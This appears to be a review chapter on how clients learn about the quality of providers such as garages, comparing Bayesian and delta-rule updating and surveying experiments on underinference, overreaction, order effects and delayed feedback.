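An owner starts by thinking that her garage has a 50% chance of doing the next job well, then sees four successes and two failures. If she uses the beta-binomial rule with a prior strength of 4, her prior counts as two imagined successes and two imagined failures. Adding the real results gives six successes out of ten, so her new estimate is 60%, whatever order the results came in.

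If she uses the delta rule with a constant rate of 0.2, the order matters a great deal.

| Jobs seen | Beta-binomial, failures last | Constant rate, failures last | Beta-binomial, failures first | Constant rate, failures first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 68% | 33% | 32% |
| 3 | 71% | 74% | 43% | 46% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 50% | 56% |
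| 5 | 67% | 64% | 56% | 65% |
| 6 | 60% | 51% | 60% | 72% |

Both rules change her belief by the same amount after the first job. They differ after that because the constant rate keeps giving the latest job a weight of 20%, while earlier jobs count for less and less. After six jobs, the latest accounts for 20% of her belief and the first for less than 7%.

The order of outcomes makes a larger difference in Hogarth and Einhorn's estimation mode. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.4, which keeps the first step the same size as before, the owner ends at 41% if the failures come last and at 71% if they come first. If they come last, she thinks less of the garage than when she began, even though she has seen twice as many successes as failures.

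Anyone who looks only at final beliefs could badly misjudge how these owners learn. Two constant-rate owners with the same learning rate can look very different when judged against 60%. The one whose failures came last looks conservative, as though six jobs had taught her almost nothing, while the one whose failures came first looks as though she overreacts. Averaging over many clients doesn't solve the problem. Across all fifteen possible orders, the constant-rate rule gives an average belief of 62%, so a group of such owners would look almost perfectly Bayesian even though few of them were individually close to 60%.

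### Where adjustment and Bayes agree

The beta-binomial rule is itself a delta rule. If the owner's estimate before the $n$-th job is $M$, and her prior strength is $s$, that estimate already rests on $s+n-1$ real and imagined outcomes. Adding one more outcome, $x$, gives

$$\frac{(s+n-1)M+x}{s+n}=M+\frac{1}{s+n}\,(x-M)$$

The learning rate is one divided by the sum of the prior strength and the number of outcomes. In the six-job example, it falls from 1/5 to 1/10. Each update reduces the weight of earlier outcomes, but the rate falls just fast enough to offset this, so every job ends up with equal weight. If the rate fell more slowly, later jobs would get more weight (recency), and if it fell faster, earlier jobs would (primacy).

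For the garages described earlier, the prior strength was 20, so the right rate would start at 1/21, just under 5%, and fall to 1/40, or 2.5%, by the twentieth job. An owner who always used a rate of 3% would update too little on each of her first thirteen jobs and too much from the fourteenth on, so she would be a slow learner only on the early jobs.

A constant rate is correct when quality drifts. Mechanics leave and owners retire, so an old record gradually stops describing the current garage. The *Kalman filter*, a 1960 engineering method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, calculates how much to discount past outcomes. It assumes that quality takes a small random step before each job, that each outcome equals quality plus random noise, and that both the steps and the noise are normally distributed. The learning rate is then the variance of the client's belief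 about quality, divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance.

Suppose the noise variance is 1, the drift variance is 0.05 per job, and the client's uncertainty before a job is 0.25. Her rate is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+1}=0.2$$

The outcome removes 20% of her uncertainty, which leaves 0.20. Before the next job, drift adds 0.05 and brings it back to 0.25. Her rate is therefore 0.2 again, and it stays there for as long as the garage keeps drifting. In general the rate settles where

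$$\frac{\lambda^2}{1-\lambda}=\frac{\text{drift variance per job}}{\text{noise variance}}$$

so a rate of 0.2 is right when drift variance per job is one twentieth of noise variance. A client who begins with more uncertainty than this uses a higher rate at first and then slows down.

The uncertainty of 0.25 in this example corresponds to a prior strength of 4, so the two columns of final beliefs in the six-job example come from almost the same reasoning. An owner who thinks the garage never changes should finish at 60%. An owner who thinks it drifts at this speed should finish near 51% if the failures were recent and near 72% if they were not. (The figures are approximate because success and failure aren't normally distributed.) If she is right about the drift, her final belief should depend on the order of the outcomes.

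A learning rate of 0.2 is probably too high for an ordinary garage. It is appropriate if the variance of the change in quality between visits is one twentieth of the noise variance. For a garage that succeeds on 70% of jobs, that means the success rate typically moves by about 10 percentage points between consecutive visits. A drift of 2 points per visit would justify a learning rate of only about 0.04. If quality doesn't change at all, an owner who uses a learning rate of 0.2 will never have a more precise estimate than a simple average of nine jobs would give her. For a garage with a constant 80% success rate, her estimate would still fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 13 points after fifty years of visits.

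Schlottmann makes a similar point about order effects in general. Real-world information often repeats itself, so settling on an opinion early can save effort, while giving more weight to recent information helps people notice that the world has changed. Relying on recent experience may serve a client well with a restaurant that changes chef every year, but badly with a garage that has had the same two mechanics for decades.

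### How strong was the prior?

Even when quality is fixed, a client who discounts evidence can be impossible to distinguish from one with a strong prior. Suppose one client has a prior strength of 4 but counts each outcome as half an outcome, while another has a prior strength of 8 and counts each outcome fully. After one success, both move from 50% to about 56%. Their estimates will always match if they see the same outcomes, because halving the weight of all the evidence is equivalent to doubling the strength of the prior. Yet the first client is conservative if her prior strength should be 4, while the second may be perfectly rational.

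Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, built a model that combines anchoring and adjustment with a beta prior. It has one parameter for the weight of the initial belief and another for the weight of each new signal, with Bayes' rule as a special case. New signals can count for more or less than earlier ones, which produces a pattern in the data that a strong prior doesn't. They argue that researchers can't tell whether a person overweights or underweights a signal without first accounting for the weight of her initial belief.

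Fitting the model to students' bets on marbles drawn from urns gave starting beliefs that differed from those the set-up implied. The students behaved much as Bayes' rule prescribes when they knew how the experimenters had filled the urn, but gave new signals too much weight when they didn't. A client choosing a garage is usually closer to the position of the students who didn't know.

### What the models leave out

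All these rules take the value of an outcome as their input. They have no step for working out what caused the outcome or whether it is final, so a modeller applying them to confounded or delayed feedback has to add one.

In the earlier garage example, luck settles half of all jobs, and 70% of those turn out well. A car owner who applies a delta rule to the raw results will mistake the garage's apparent success rate for its quality. She can correct for this by subtracting the average contribution of luck, 0.35, from each result and dividing by one half, so that a success counts as 1.3 and a failure as −0.7. The corrected results are right on average but vary about twice as widely, so the first learning rate should fall from 1/21 to about 1/84. One success should then move her estimate of the garage's quality from 70% to 70.7%. Without the correction, it would move to 71.4%, twice as far as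 the evidence justifies.

She could instead account for luck by adjusting the evidence value in Hogarth and Einhorn's equation. If she knows that her car broke down because she left the headlights on, she can give that breakdown a value of zero in evaluation mode, and her belief won't change. This doesn't work in estimation mode, where her belief stays the same only if the evidence value equals it. If she scores an uninformative job at 0.5 because it could have gone either way, she will lower her opinion of a garage she had rated at 0.8.

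When something besides the provider has a lasting effect on outcomes, the client needs a separate belief about it. In the earlier example, a garage and a car together produced six more months of trouble-free driving than average. Suppose the owner starts with no opinion about either, predicts the total, and divides each prediction error between the two. If she uses the same learning rate for both, she will eventually credit three months to each. If the garage's rate is three times the car's, she will credit four and a half months to the garage and one and a half to the car. Bayes' rule gave the same two answers under different prior assumptions about how much garages and cars vary, and here the learning rates take the place of those assumptions.

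Delay can also distort the estimate by changing the order in which results arrive. The taxi firm described earlier had a hundred repairs done in one week, and bad repairs could fail at any time over the next two years. If the manager waits for results to become final, the failures reach him one by one, while all the successes become final together at the end of the two years. At a good garage he records about twenty failures and then eighty successes. With a constant rate of 0.2, his estimate drops from 50% to below 1% and then climbs to almost 100%. At a poor garage he records forty failures and then sixty successes, but his estimate still ends at almost 100%. The beta-binomial rule with a prior strength of 4 would have given 79% for the good garage and 60% for the poor one, because it ignores the order.

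### Telling them apart from Bayes

The simplest test of whether people follow Bayes' rule is to show two people the same outcomes in different orders. If they know that quality is fixed, any difference between their final beliefs counts against the rule. But a Bayesian who suspects that quality is changing should give recent outcomes more weight. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) gives another exception, in which the order of two questions affects a person's answers because she already believes the questions are correlated.

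A better test of Hogarth and Einhorn's model is to vary when people report their beliefs. A Bayesian who believes quality drifts should give the same final answer whether she reports after every job or only at the end. Their model allows recency in the first case and primacy in the second. People asked only at the end might still update after every job, which would weaken the contrast, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out the model.

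The size of a single step can also distinguish the model from Bayes' rule. Suppose the learning rate for failures is set to match the Bayesian fall from 50% to 33%. In evaluation mode, the same rate takes an owner who is 90% sure that her garage is good down to 60%, whereas Bayes' rule takes her only to 82%. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues designed experiments around the prediction, described in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, that the same bad news lowers a higher anchor by more. This prediction differs from Bayes' rule only if the owner is judging which kind of garage it is. If she is estimating its success rate under a beta prior of a given strength, a failure should lower a high estimate by more points under Bayes' rule too.

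Researchers can also compare clients who hold the same belief based on different amounts of evidence. Suppose one owner estimates a 60% success rate after six jobs, and another estimates 60% after sixty-six. If both started with a prior strength of 4, one more failure should lower the first estimate to about 55% and the second only to 59%. A constant learning rate of 0.2 would lower both to 48%. It helps to track individuals, because a smooth average can hide beliefs that stay unchanged and then jump, as in the model that Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2017) tested in *Sticky Belief Adjustment*.

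If a garage can only be good or bad, an owner's current probability that hers is good contains everything she needs from the past. Two Bayesian owners at 60% should therefore react identically to the next job, however they reached that figure. Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step model predicts the same if both owners are equally sensitive to new evidence and their sensitivity stays constant. Sarnoff, a Princeton economist, found cases where current belief was not sufficient in this way, and attributes them to people processing signals in aggregate. If so, some people remember more of the record than their current belief, and neither Bayes' rule nor a simple adjustment after each outcome fully describes how they learn.

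## Laboratory tests with prompt, clear signals

To test whether people update their beliefs too slowly, an experimenter can use a bag of poker chips to stand for a provider, such as a garage, and each chip drawn to stand for the result of one job. Participants know what the two possible bags contain and how the experimenter chose between them. They see each chip as soon as it is drawn, and only the bag affects its colour, so the experimenter can calculate exactly how likely each bag is.

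### Eight red chips and four blue

The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the standard example in 1968. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue, and participants estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. That leaves four red chips and odds of

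$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{4}\approx 29.6$$

or a probability of 97%. Most people's intuitive answer is about 70% or 80%, according to Edwards's account in Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review of the field. A single red chip would have justified 70%.

Edwards's example was hypothetical, but psychologists ran dozens of experiments with real chips, mostly between 1964 and 1973. In one of the first, Phillips and Edwards (1966) had participants give a new probability after every chip in a series of twenty, and then told them which bag the chips had come from. By the fourth series, participants' answers were closer to the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, but still not extreme enough.

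Sample size seems to affect people's estimates much less than it should. In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one third. When 8 of 12 cards drawn were Xs, the median estimate of the probability that they came from the first deck was 70%, but the correct answer was 94%. With 4 Xs in 6 cards, the median was 68% instead of 80%. With 40 in 60, it was 70% again, although the correct answer was 99.9999%. People may have simply reported the proportion of Xs, which was two thirds each time.

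Other experiments that Benjamin reviews find that sample size has some effect on people's judgments, but the proportion has a much larger one. When Evans and Dusoir (1977) asked which was better evidence that a coin favours heads, 8 heads in 10 tosses or 70 in 100, more than two thirds of participants chose the 8 in 10, although the 70 in 100 is far stronger evidence. A client makes the same mistake when they compare garages by average rating and hardly consider the number of ratings.

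### Separate weights for evidence and prior

A wrong answer can come from misusing the evidence, the prior, or both. The economist David Grether separated the two in 1980 by giving each its own exponent:

$$\text{reported odds}=(\text{likelihood ratio})^{c}\times(\text{prior odds})^{d}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a regression, in which $c$ is the weight on the evidence and $d$ the weight on the prior. A Bayesian has $c=d=1$. A person with $c$ below 1 underweights the evidence, which Benjamin calls *underinference*, and one with $d$ below 1 underweights the prior, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. If the two bags are equally likely, the prior odds are 1 and $d$ has no effect, so any error must come from $c$. For example, an answer of 75% to Edwards's problem implies a $c$ of about 0.32.

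Benjamin pooled results from 16 papers in which participants saw all the draws at once, and separately collected estimates from eight papers in which draws arrived one at a time.

| How participants saw the evidence | Weight on evidence, $c$ | Weight on prior, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All draws at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All draws at once, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One draw only | 0.70 | – |
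| One draw only, with payment for accuracy | 0.86 | – |
| Draws one at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Large samples whose correct answers are extreme strongly influence the figure of 0.20. Underinference is much smaller for a single draw, which is closer to the position of a client who has just had one repair. All nine papers that varied only the number of draws found more underinference in larger samples.

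Underinference also gets worse as each draw becomes more informative, or more *diagnostic*. In the pooled data, raising the share of the majority colour from 60% to 80% lowers $c$ by about 0.19. People treat a chip from an 80/20 bag as stronger evidence than one from a 60/40 bag, but they underestimate how much stronger it is.

Suppose the car owner has the average weights for draws that arrive one at a time, and is 90% sure that her garage is good. After a failure, her confidence should fall to 82%, and it falls to 83%. She appears to update almost correctly, but only because her two errors, discounting her earlier belief and underweighting the new evidence, nearly cancel. After a success, her confidence should rise to 92%, but it falls to 89%, because discounting her earlier belief lowers it more than the good news raises it.

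If she starts at 50% and sees eleven successes in a row, she should be about 96% sure, but with these weights she reaches only 72%. She will never get past 78%, however long the run continues. The weights are averages, though, and the estimates differ between experiments. The eight estimates of $c$ range from 0.25 to 1.23, and those of $d$ from 0.51 to 1.88.

### Where the error comes from

People might underinfer because they combine evidence badly or because they misjudge what each bag would produce. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards tested this in 1968 with 24 students. The students first inferred which bag various samples came from, then estimated how often each bag would produce each possible sample. For samples of five or eight chips, they overestimated how often unusual results occur. When the experimenters applied Bayes' rule to the students' own estimates, the results very nearly matched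 the students' inferences. A second study with 17 participants found the same.

If that is right, the students were updating correctly from a false model of how outcomes arise. They believed that a mostly blue bag would quite often yield eight reds out of twelve, so they didn't find eight reds very informative. This can't be the full explanation, because people also underinfer from a single chip. As Benjamin points out, someone who knows that 70% of the chips are red probably believes that the chance of drawing a red one is 70%. Some people may also dislike giving answers near 0% or 100%, which would make their reports less extreme than their beliefs.

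Practice has limited benefits. Martin and Gettys (1969) gave participants 200 problems and found almost no learning, whether the feedback after each problem was the true source or the correct probability. Donnell and DuCharme (1975) eliminated underinference by giving the correct probability after each problem, mostly within the first ten. But when they switched to a type of problem that untrained people usually get right, the trained participants gave answers that were too extreme. They had apparently learnt to give more extreme answers without getting better at judging evidence. Real clients get even less help, because nobody tells them the correct probability.

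### When people move too far

Almost all of this work used fairly strong evidence. In the experiments with one draw from a symmetric pair of bags, the majority colour always made up at least 60% of the bag. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) also tested weaker evidence. Its 500 participants saw single cards from one of two decks, with majorities that ranged from barely over half to about 95%. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so the proportions were awkward to calculate.

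Nearly all participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but the size of the move varied too little with the strength of the card. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as informative. The average participant switched from overreacting to underreacting at a card that justified moving from 50% to about 64%. When both decks had the same composition, 96% of participants stayed at exactly 50%, so they weren't moving just because they had seen a card.

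Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that people know which way to move their beliefs but are unsure how far. Someone who can't tell whether a piece of news is strong or weak may sensibly treat it as somewhere in between, so she overreacts to weak news and underreacts to strong news. The theory predicts a larger effect in people with a rougher idea of how strong the evidence is. The effect was larger in participants whose answers were more erratic, in those who scored worse on a short reasoning test, and in earlier rounds.

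This matters for the car owner because a single repair is weak evidence. One success at a garage should take her from 50% to 57%, which is below the point where people switch from overreacting to underreacting. One failure should take her to 33%, which is about at that point. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to unequal pairs of decks, which resemble the garage more closely, and it implies that she would move to about 60% after a success and 33% after a failure. If luck settles half of all jobs, a success should take her only to 54%, but the curve implies 57%, which would be correct if the garage determined all of its own results.

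Applying these results to repairs is an extrapolation from cards, but they suggest that an owner who updates her opinion after each visit is more likely to change it too much than too little. She could still underreact to a long record, such as ten years of invoices, because many weak results add up to strong evidence. The participants responded less to several cards than to one card with the same total strength.

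Benjamin describes a direct comparison of this kind by Griffin and Tversky (1992). Participants judged which of two sources had produced a sample in which 7, 8, 9 or 10 of 12 results were of one type.

| Results of one type | Sources at 60% and 50%: Bayes' rule | Median answer | Sources at 60% and 25%: Bayes' rule | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 54% | 55% | 95% | 60% |
| 8 | 64% | 66% | 98% | 70% |
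| 9 | 72% | 75% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 85% | 99.9% | 90% |

The answers are nearly the same in both halves of the table, although the right answers are very different. Clients who use similar rules of thumb in every market will look hasty where providers are much alike and slow where they differ a lot.

In 2005, Cade Massey and George Wu found a related pattern when the source of the signals could change. Participants watched a series of red and blue balls and judged whether the source had switched from mostly red to mostly blue. They overreacted when switches were rare and each ball was weak evidence, and underreacted when switches were common and each ball was strong evidence. Massey and Wu called this *system neglect* because people focused on the latest signals and too little on the system that produced them.

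Awkward fractions are not the only cause of the trouble. Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win, before and after it scored or missed. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are strong evidence. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute such errors to limited attention followed by imprecise processing. Their model predicts overreaction in complex environments, and judging a real garage is certainly more complex than judging a bag of chips in a laboratory.

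The wording of the question can also reverse the error. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), people given the same information underreacted when they inferred a hidden state but overreacted when they forecast the next outcome. If the owner behaves like this, then after one failed repair she will be too slow to conclude that her garage is poor and too quick to expect the next repair to fail. A researcher who asked her only one of these questions would miss one of the errors.

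Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, told participants the starting probability of two states, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6, and then gave them a series of noisy signals. The average belief was close to the Bayesian benchmark, but individuals varied widely around it, so averages can mislead. Some participants stood to earn a bonus if one of the states was true, and they gave no more weight to signals in its favour than to signals against it. A financial stake in good news therefore didn't seem to distort learning here, though clients who chose a provider themselves may also have their pride at stake.

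### The same evidence in a different order

The clearest way to tell Hogarth and Einhorn's model from Bayes' rule is to vary when people report their beliefs. Qiao and Lagnado did this in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, using a fictional murder case. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and varied which side came first. Among participants who judged the defendant after every piece, the average probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among those who judged only after each side's full set of evidence, the order made no reliable difference.

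The first result is the recency effect that the model predicts. The second goes against the model, because Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency in complex tasks whether people judge evidence piece by piece or all at once. In a follow-up, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The gap shrank to about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Recency therefore seems to depend on people judging the later evidence piece by piece, although a study of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

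Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant was guilty and if she was innocent. The piece-by-piece group's judgments of guilt were generally close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own ratings. If these people combined the evidence correctly and still reached different conclusions, the order may have changed how strong each piece seemed to them. A driver who has just had two breakdowns might likewise take an odd engine noise more seriously than she would have before them.

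Drawing beads from bags allows a stricter test because the experimenters know how strong the evidence from each bead is. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed people eight beads one at a time and asked for a probability after each. They paired each sequence with one that had the same beads in reverse order. Participants gave more weight to later beads, and changed their estimates more when a bead contradicted their current belief than when it agreed.

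Base-rate neglect would produce both effects, because each new belief becomes the prior for the next update. With a prior weight of 0.88, the value Ashinoff and colleagues used to illustrate their model, the first of eight beads has 41% as much influence as the last. They suggest that people hold their earlier beliefs imprecisely in mind and so sensibly give them less weight. The screen kept a record of every bead drawn, so the discounting can't simply come from forgetting beads. A car owner who keeps all her receipts may still discount her earlier beliefs in the same way.

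Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, found that a minority of people may account for most of a recency effect. Participants saw four signals, three of which agreed, and the position of the conflicting signal varied. Only a quarter to a third of participants showed an order effect. In that group, beliefs were between 25 and 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and some people ended up favouring the side that most of the evidence opposed. Most of the others reached about the same belief whatever the order. An average over both groups would show moderate recency, although hardly any participants did.

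The experiment also compared how people updated from beliefs they had formed by watching signals with how they updated from identical beliefs supplied by the experimenter. For example, someone who had reached 70% by watching signals was later given a prior of 70% and shown the same next signal. Updated beliefs were up to 15 points more extreme when people had formed the starting belief themselves. Beliefs also became 4 to 10 points more extreme as signals accumulated, even when the extra signals cancelled out, which fits Sarnoff's explanation that people process signals in aggregate.

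This is a problem for Grether's equation, which treats the current belief as a complete summary of the past and fitted poorly after the first update. It also casts doubt on the prediction that the car owner can never get past 78%, since that figure comes from applying the equation repeatedly. Finally, it suggests that clients may react differently to the same news about two garages they rate equally, if they know one from experience and the other from a friend's recommendation.

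### Deciding whether to move at all

Some people seem to update their beliefs slowly because they often don't update them at all. Benjamin cites experiments in which a third to a half of participants left their answer unchanged after a new signal. *Belief adjustment* (Henckel, Menzies and colleagues, 2021) uses a *double-hurdle model*, in which a person first decides whether to revise her belief and then decides by how much.

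A laboratory test of the model involved 245 students in Norwich. A computer chose one of two urns, with a 60% chance of choosing the first, and drew eight balls from it one at a time. One urn had seven white balls and three orange, and the other had three white and seven orange. After each ball, the students gave a new probability for which urn the computer had chosen. They repeated the exercise seven times, with up to £18 at stake on one answer picked at random.

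Participants changed their beliefs only about half the time. When they did, they changed them by about 80% of the amount Bayes' rule required. Many waited for a good deal of evidence before updating, and those who updated less often tended to make larger changes. Multiplying the two figures gives a crude average response of about 40% of the Bayesian one, but this average hides how often participants did not update at all.

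Henckel and colleagues also gave one group an optional, unpaid counting task. It made students less likely to revise their beliefs and reduced the size of the revisions they did make. Another group had to check a sum to find out the colour of each ball, which had a smaller effect, and only on whether they revised. The distraction result is relevant outside the laboratory because most clients have other things to think about besides their provider. Someone who collects her car on the way to work may never consider whether to revise her opinion of the garage.

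These results don't establish that private beliefs stay the same between reports, because a student who thinks a ball should change her estimate by two percentage points may not bother to change her answer. The same ambiguity is central to a dispute about how people estimate a success rate that can change.

In 2014, the psychologist Randy Gallistel and colleagues had ten people watch thousands of red and green circles and use a slider to show the proportion they thought was red. The true proportion changed now and then without warning. The participants tracked it well, but they typically left the slider alone for many circles and then moved it in one step. Gallistel and colleagues concluded that people keep an estimate until it no longer fits the evidence and then replace it, rather than adjusting it after each outcome as a delta rule would.

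Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg disputed this in 2023. They argued that participants had two tasks, estimating the proportion and reporting when they thought it had changed. They modelled the estimates with a delta rule and the detection of changes with a second process, which accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. This combination reproduced the main patterns in the original data and fitted that data better than Gallistel and colleagues' model.

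The later paper makes the stronger case, but it mostly shows that people may change their beliefs gradually even when they move a slider in steps. It doesn't prove that they do, because a model can fit the data well and still describe the wrong mental process. For researchers who study clients, this means that a sudden change in a rating may not reflect a sudden change in opinion. A customer who gives her garage four stars for three years and then drops it to one may have changed her mind in an afternoon, or she may have been losing faith for months.

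### Which model fits which task

Grether's equation works reasonably well for a single piece of evidence and a stated prior if the weight on the evidence falls as the evidence gets stronger. A constant weight would wrongly describe people as uniformly slow to update. Hogarth and Einhorn's model correctly predicts recency on average for mixed evidence that people judge piece by piece, but its prediction for complex evidence judged in larger batches failed in the murder case. For a run of signals from a fixed source, no single rule does well. Sarnoff's majority behaved more like people who take stock of the whole record, while the minority reacted strongly to the latest surprise. The double-hurdle model is useful for describing people who often give the same answer twice. A delta rule with a separate process for detecting changes is the best supported of these accounts for a rate that changes,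 though the data come from only ten people.

People underreact to strong evidence and large samples, a finding that has held up for sixty years. But they are most likely to overreact when they have a few weak results that arrive separately, as clients with sparse, noisy feedback usually do. None of these models supports a general claim that people learn slowly.

Urn experiments can reveal little about a client's larger difficulty, which is working out how the signals arise, because the experimenter explains this to participants. They know that every chip came from the bag. The car owner has to work this out from the same few repairs that she is using to judge the garage, so she can easily blame the garage for a breakdown that it didn't cause.

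## Experiments in which feedback is late, selective or absent

Participants in the poker-chip experiments saw every draw immediately. But clients may wait months for a result, hear nothing about the providers they turned down, or never learn whether the advice they took was right. Other experiments recreate these conditions, though participants usually learn about something other than a provider. Many of these experiments record only how well people perform, which doesn't reliably show what they believe.

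### Seconds of delay

Studies of how people learn to sort things into categories use the shortest delays. In a typical task, a participant sees a striped pattern, assigns it to group A or group B, and finds out whether the answer was right. Some categories, called *rule-based*, follow a rule that people can put into words, such as "wide stripes belong to A". Others, called *information-integration* categories, depend on a hard-to-describe combination of features, such as the width and angle of the stripes.

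Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared immediate and delayed feedback in both kinds of task. Delay did not affect accuracy in the rule-based task, but lowered it in the information-integration task. Judging by the models that best fitted their answers, participants who received delayed feedback there relied more on simple rules, which didn't suit the task.

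The usual explanation is that people have two learning systems. One tests rules deliberately and can use delayed feedback. The other strengthens whatever response came just before a reward, and works only if the reward arrives while a brief trace of the response remains in the brain. Smith, Boomer and colleagues tested this more severely in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*. They held back all feedback until the end of each block of trials, then grouped the good results and the bad results separately so that participants couldn't match results to answers. Information-integration learning disappeared, while rule-based learning survived.

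Ordinary forgetting may explain part of the effect. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009) found in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* that delay also harmed rule-based learning when the task made heavy demands on working memory. They suggest that the remembered boundary between the categories drifts while people wait. The Chinese paper *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响* compared delays of half a second and three seconds. The longer delay hurt information-integration learning when a striped image filled the wait, but not when the screen was black. A second Chinese paper, *反馈延迟对信息整合类别学习的影响*, found that the harm depended on how precisely participants remembered the pattern. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) also questioned the two-system account, based on four experiments reported in *The effect of feedback delay and feedback type on perceptual category learning*.

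It is unclear how much of this applies to delays of months or years. A car owner can't learn about her garage through a system that needs feedback within seconds, so she has to reason deliberately, and short delays do little harm to deliberate reasoning. But none of these participants had to remember for a year which garage had fixed which fault. If any finding carries over, it is probably that people fall back on simple rules. An owner who gets feedback late may decide that expensive garages are better, even if quality depends on a mixture of things she can't easily put into words.

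### Orders that haven't arrived

Management simulations have longer delays, at least in simulated time. In the beer game, which Sterman (1987) describes in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain and usually waits three or four weeks for it, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from the fifth week.

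The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. When stocks ran low, players ordered more beer, then ordered more again while they waited for it to arrive. They should have taken into account all the beer they already had on order, but Sterman estimated that they counted 34% of it on average, and that only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds. One factory player ignored it entirely, worked up to ordering 50 cases a week, and ended up with 69 cases in stock.

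Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, removed the other players and the missing information. Forty-nine people, including economists and company presidents, each ordered capital equipment for a simulated economy after a small, permanent rise in demand. The screen showed every relevant figure except future demand, and there was no time limit. The best possible score, measured as the average gap between demand and capacity, was 19, but the mean was 591, or 432 without one extreme result. In 27 of the 49 cases, Sterman found no reliable sign that the person had allowed for equipment already on order.

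Forgetting can't easily explain these results. Players in Sterman's beer game wrote down their orders each simulated week, and because a whole game took about 90 minutes, a four-week delay lasted ten minutes at most. They had the information but didn't use it. Because the delays were so short, we can't learn much from the game about what people forget over a real month.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from delay alone, because neither experiment included a version without delay. In the 1989 experiment, ordering equipment also raised demand for equipment. When Sterman simulated the average player's ordering rule without that loop and with a constant delivery time, the economy settled down quickly. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied the strength and delay of such side effects. Stronger side effects worsened performance, but he could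 not show that the length of the delay had an effect. But in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) found that longer delays and stronger side effects both worsened performance.

These findings are mostly about performance, but the beer game also produced some evidence about beliefs, because Sterman asked players afterwards to sketch what customers had ordered. Customers' orders had risen once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stayed constant, but most players drew a large rise, to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases a week, followed by a collapse. Most players blamed customers for swings that the teams had created themselves, although only the retailers had seen customers' orders and the others had to guess. Croson and Donohue, in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, later found that swings in orders still grew along the chain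 in controlled versions of the game.

A client makes a similar mistake if she responds to a problem again before her first response has had time to work. For example, a taxi firm's manager might switch garages because of frequent breakdowns, see no improvement after a month, and switch again.

### Results credited to the wrong cause

The taxi manager could misjudge a garage even if he waited much longer. Suppose his firm needs 100 repairs a month and has always used a poor garage, where 40% of repairs eventually fail, with the failures spread evenly over the two years after the repair. He sees 40 failures a month. He then moves all the work to a good garage, where only 20% fail. Six months later there are still about 35 failures a month, of which 30 are from repairs by the old garage. If he sets those 35 failures against this month's 100 repairs, the new garage appears to succeed 65% of the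 time, which is closer to the poor garage's 60% than to its true 80%.

*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) studied this kind of wrong pairing with simulated learners. A manager divides resources among three activities, sees the resulting output, and tries to find the best division. He might split his employees' time between production, maintenance and improving the process. Four versions of the manager learn in different ways, from repeating whatever has worked to running regressions with the correct formula.

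*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, an earlier version of the work, reports that without delays, all four versions of the model reached between 94% and nearly 100% of the best possible output on average, compared with 74.5% for a random division. The modellers then delayed the effect of the most productive activity by up to 16 periods, while the manager still assumed that it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four versions eventually did worse than the random division. In many runs, the manager settled on a poor division and stopped searching, as though it were the best available.

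More experience wouldn't have helped these managers, because they kept matching results to the wrong decisions. When they knew the true length of the delays, all four learned reliably. Rahmandad and colleagues accept that a sensible manager would eventually start to question his assumption about timing, but they leave this for later research. Their simulations therefore show the effect of a mistaken assumption that lasts, but not how long people would hold on to it.

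The simulations grew out of fieldwork in a manufacturing company, where some managers had apparently made this mistake about their workers. When a manager pushes people to work harder, output rises at once, partly because they skip maintenance. The breakdowns come later, and the manager doesn't connect them with the pressure. Some managers blamed the workers instead, and came to believe that they were lazy and needed constant supervision.

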